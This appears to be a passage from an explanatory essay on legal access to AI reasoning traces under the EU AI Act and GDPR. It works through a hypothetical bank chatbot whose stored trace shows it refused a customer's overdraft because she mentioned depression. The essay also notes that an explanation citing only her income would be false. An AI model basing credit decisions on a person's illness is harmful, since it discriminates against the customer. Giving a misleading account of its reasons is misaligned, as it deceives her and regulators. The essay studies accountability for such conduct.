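This dispute is about conversations, but the same legal reasoning could apply to raw traces. If a provider has stored traces that are relevant to a claim, a US court can order the provider to produce them, and can protect trade secrets by limiting who reads them. Litigation may therefore give an outsider a better chance of seeing a hosted model's raw reasoning than any of the rights to an explanation.

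### A bank, a customer and a regulator

Suppose an EU bank launches a support chatbot in January 2028. The chatbot answers questions about cards and decides whether to raise customers' overdraft limits. The bank runs an open-weight model and automatically stores the model's reasoning.

On 10 February, a customer reports a lost card to her bank's chatbot, then asks it to raise her overdraft limit from €500 to €1,500. She mentions that she's working fewer hours while being treated for depression. The chatbot refuses, and its reasoning trace reads, "Income €1,600. Ill, may lose job. Refuse." On 1 March, she asks the bank to delete the conversation. On 20 March, the financial regulator asks for the bank's records of refused overdrafts.

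The chatbot is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness, and the bank launched it after the new rules took effect. The bank must therefore keep the logs until at least 10 August, or longer if financial services law requires it. The bank normally has one month to answer the customer's request.

Each of the two EU laws seems to make an exception for the other here. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a legal obligation requires the data to be kept. A sensible reading is that the AI Act requires a record of the refusal, and the GDPR limits that record to what its purpose requires. On that reading, the bank can delete part of the conversation and has to tell the customer why it is keeping the rest.

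| Record | After the customer's request | When the regulator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about the lost card | Delete, unless another rule applies | Nothing to provide |
| Overdraft request, income data, tool calls, model version, refusal | Keep until at least 10 August | Provide |
| Reasoning trace | Keep, but restrict access | Provide if the regulator needs it |
| Copies used for testing or statistics | Delete | Nothing to provide |

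The trace is the hardest record to handle. It contains a guess about the customer's job and a reference to her health, which would normally be good reasons to delete it. It's also the best evidence that the bank may have based an automated decision on her illness, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only in narrow circumstances, such as with her explicit consent. Deleting it would probably protect the bank more than the customer. The bank should tell her what the trace contains and limit its use to her possible claim and the authorities' enquiries.

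She can also ask why the chatbot refused her. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. She may not need Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. To work out what to tell her, the bank could run her request repeatedly, with and without the sentence about depression. If approvals rose from 2 in 50 to 31 in 50 without it, an explanation that mentioned only her income would be false.

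The regulator may not need her medical details to count refusals. The bank could first provide the decisions and the data behind them, then individual traces if the regulator wants to know whether illness affected the results. If the bank had deleted everything on 1 March, it would have had nothing to provide on 20 March and would probably have broken the AI Act.

With a hosted model, the bank might hold only an encrypted copy of the line about her illness, and the regulator would need the provider's help to read it.
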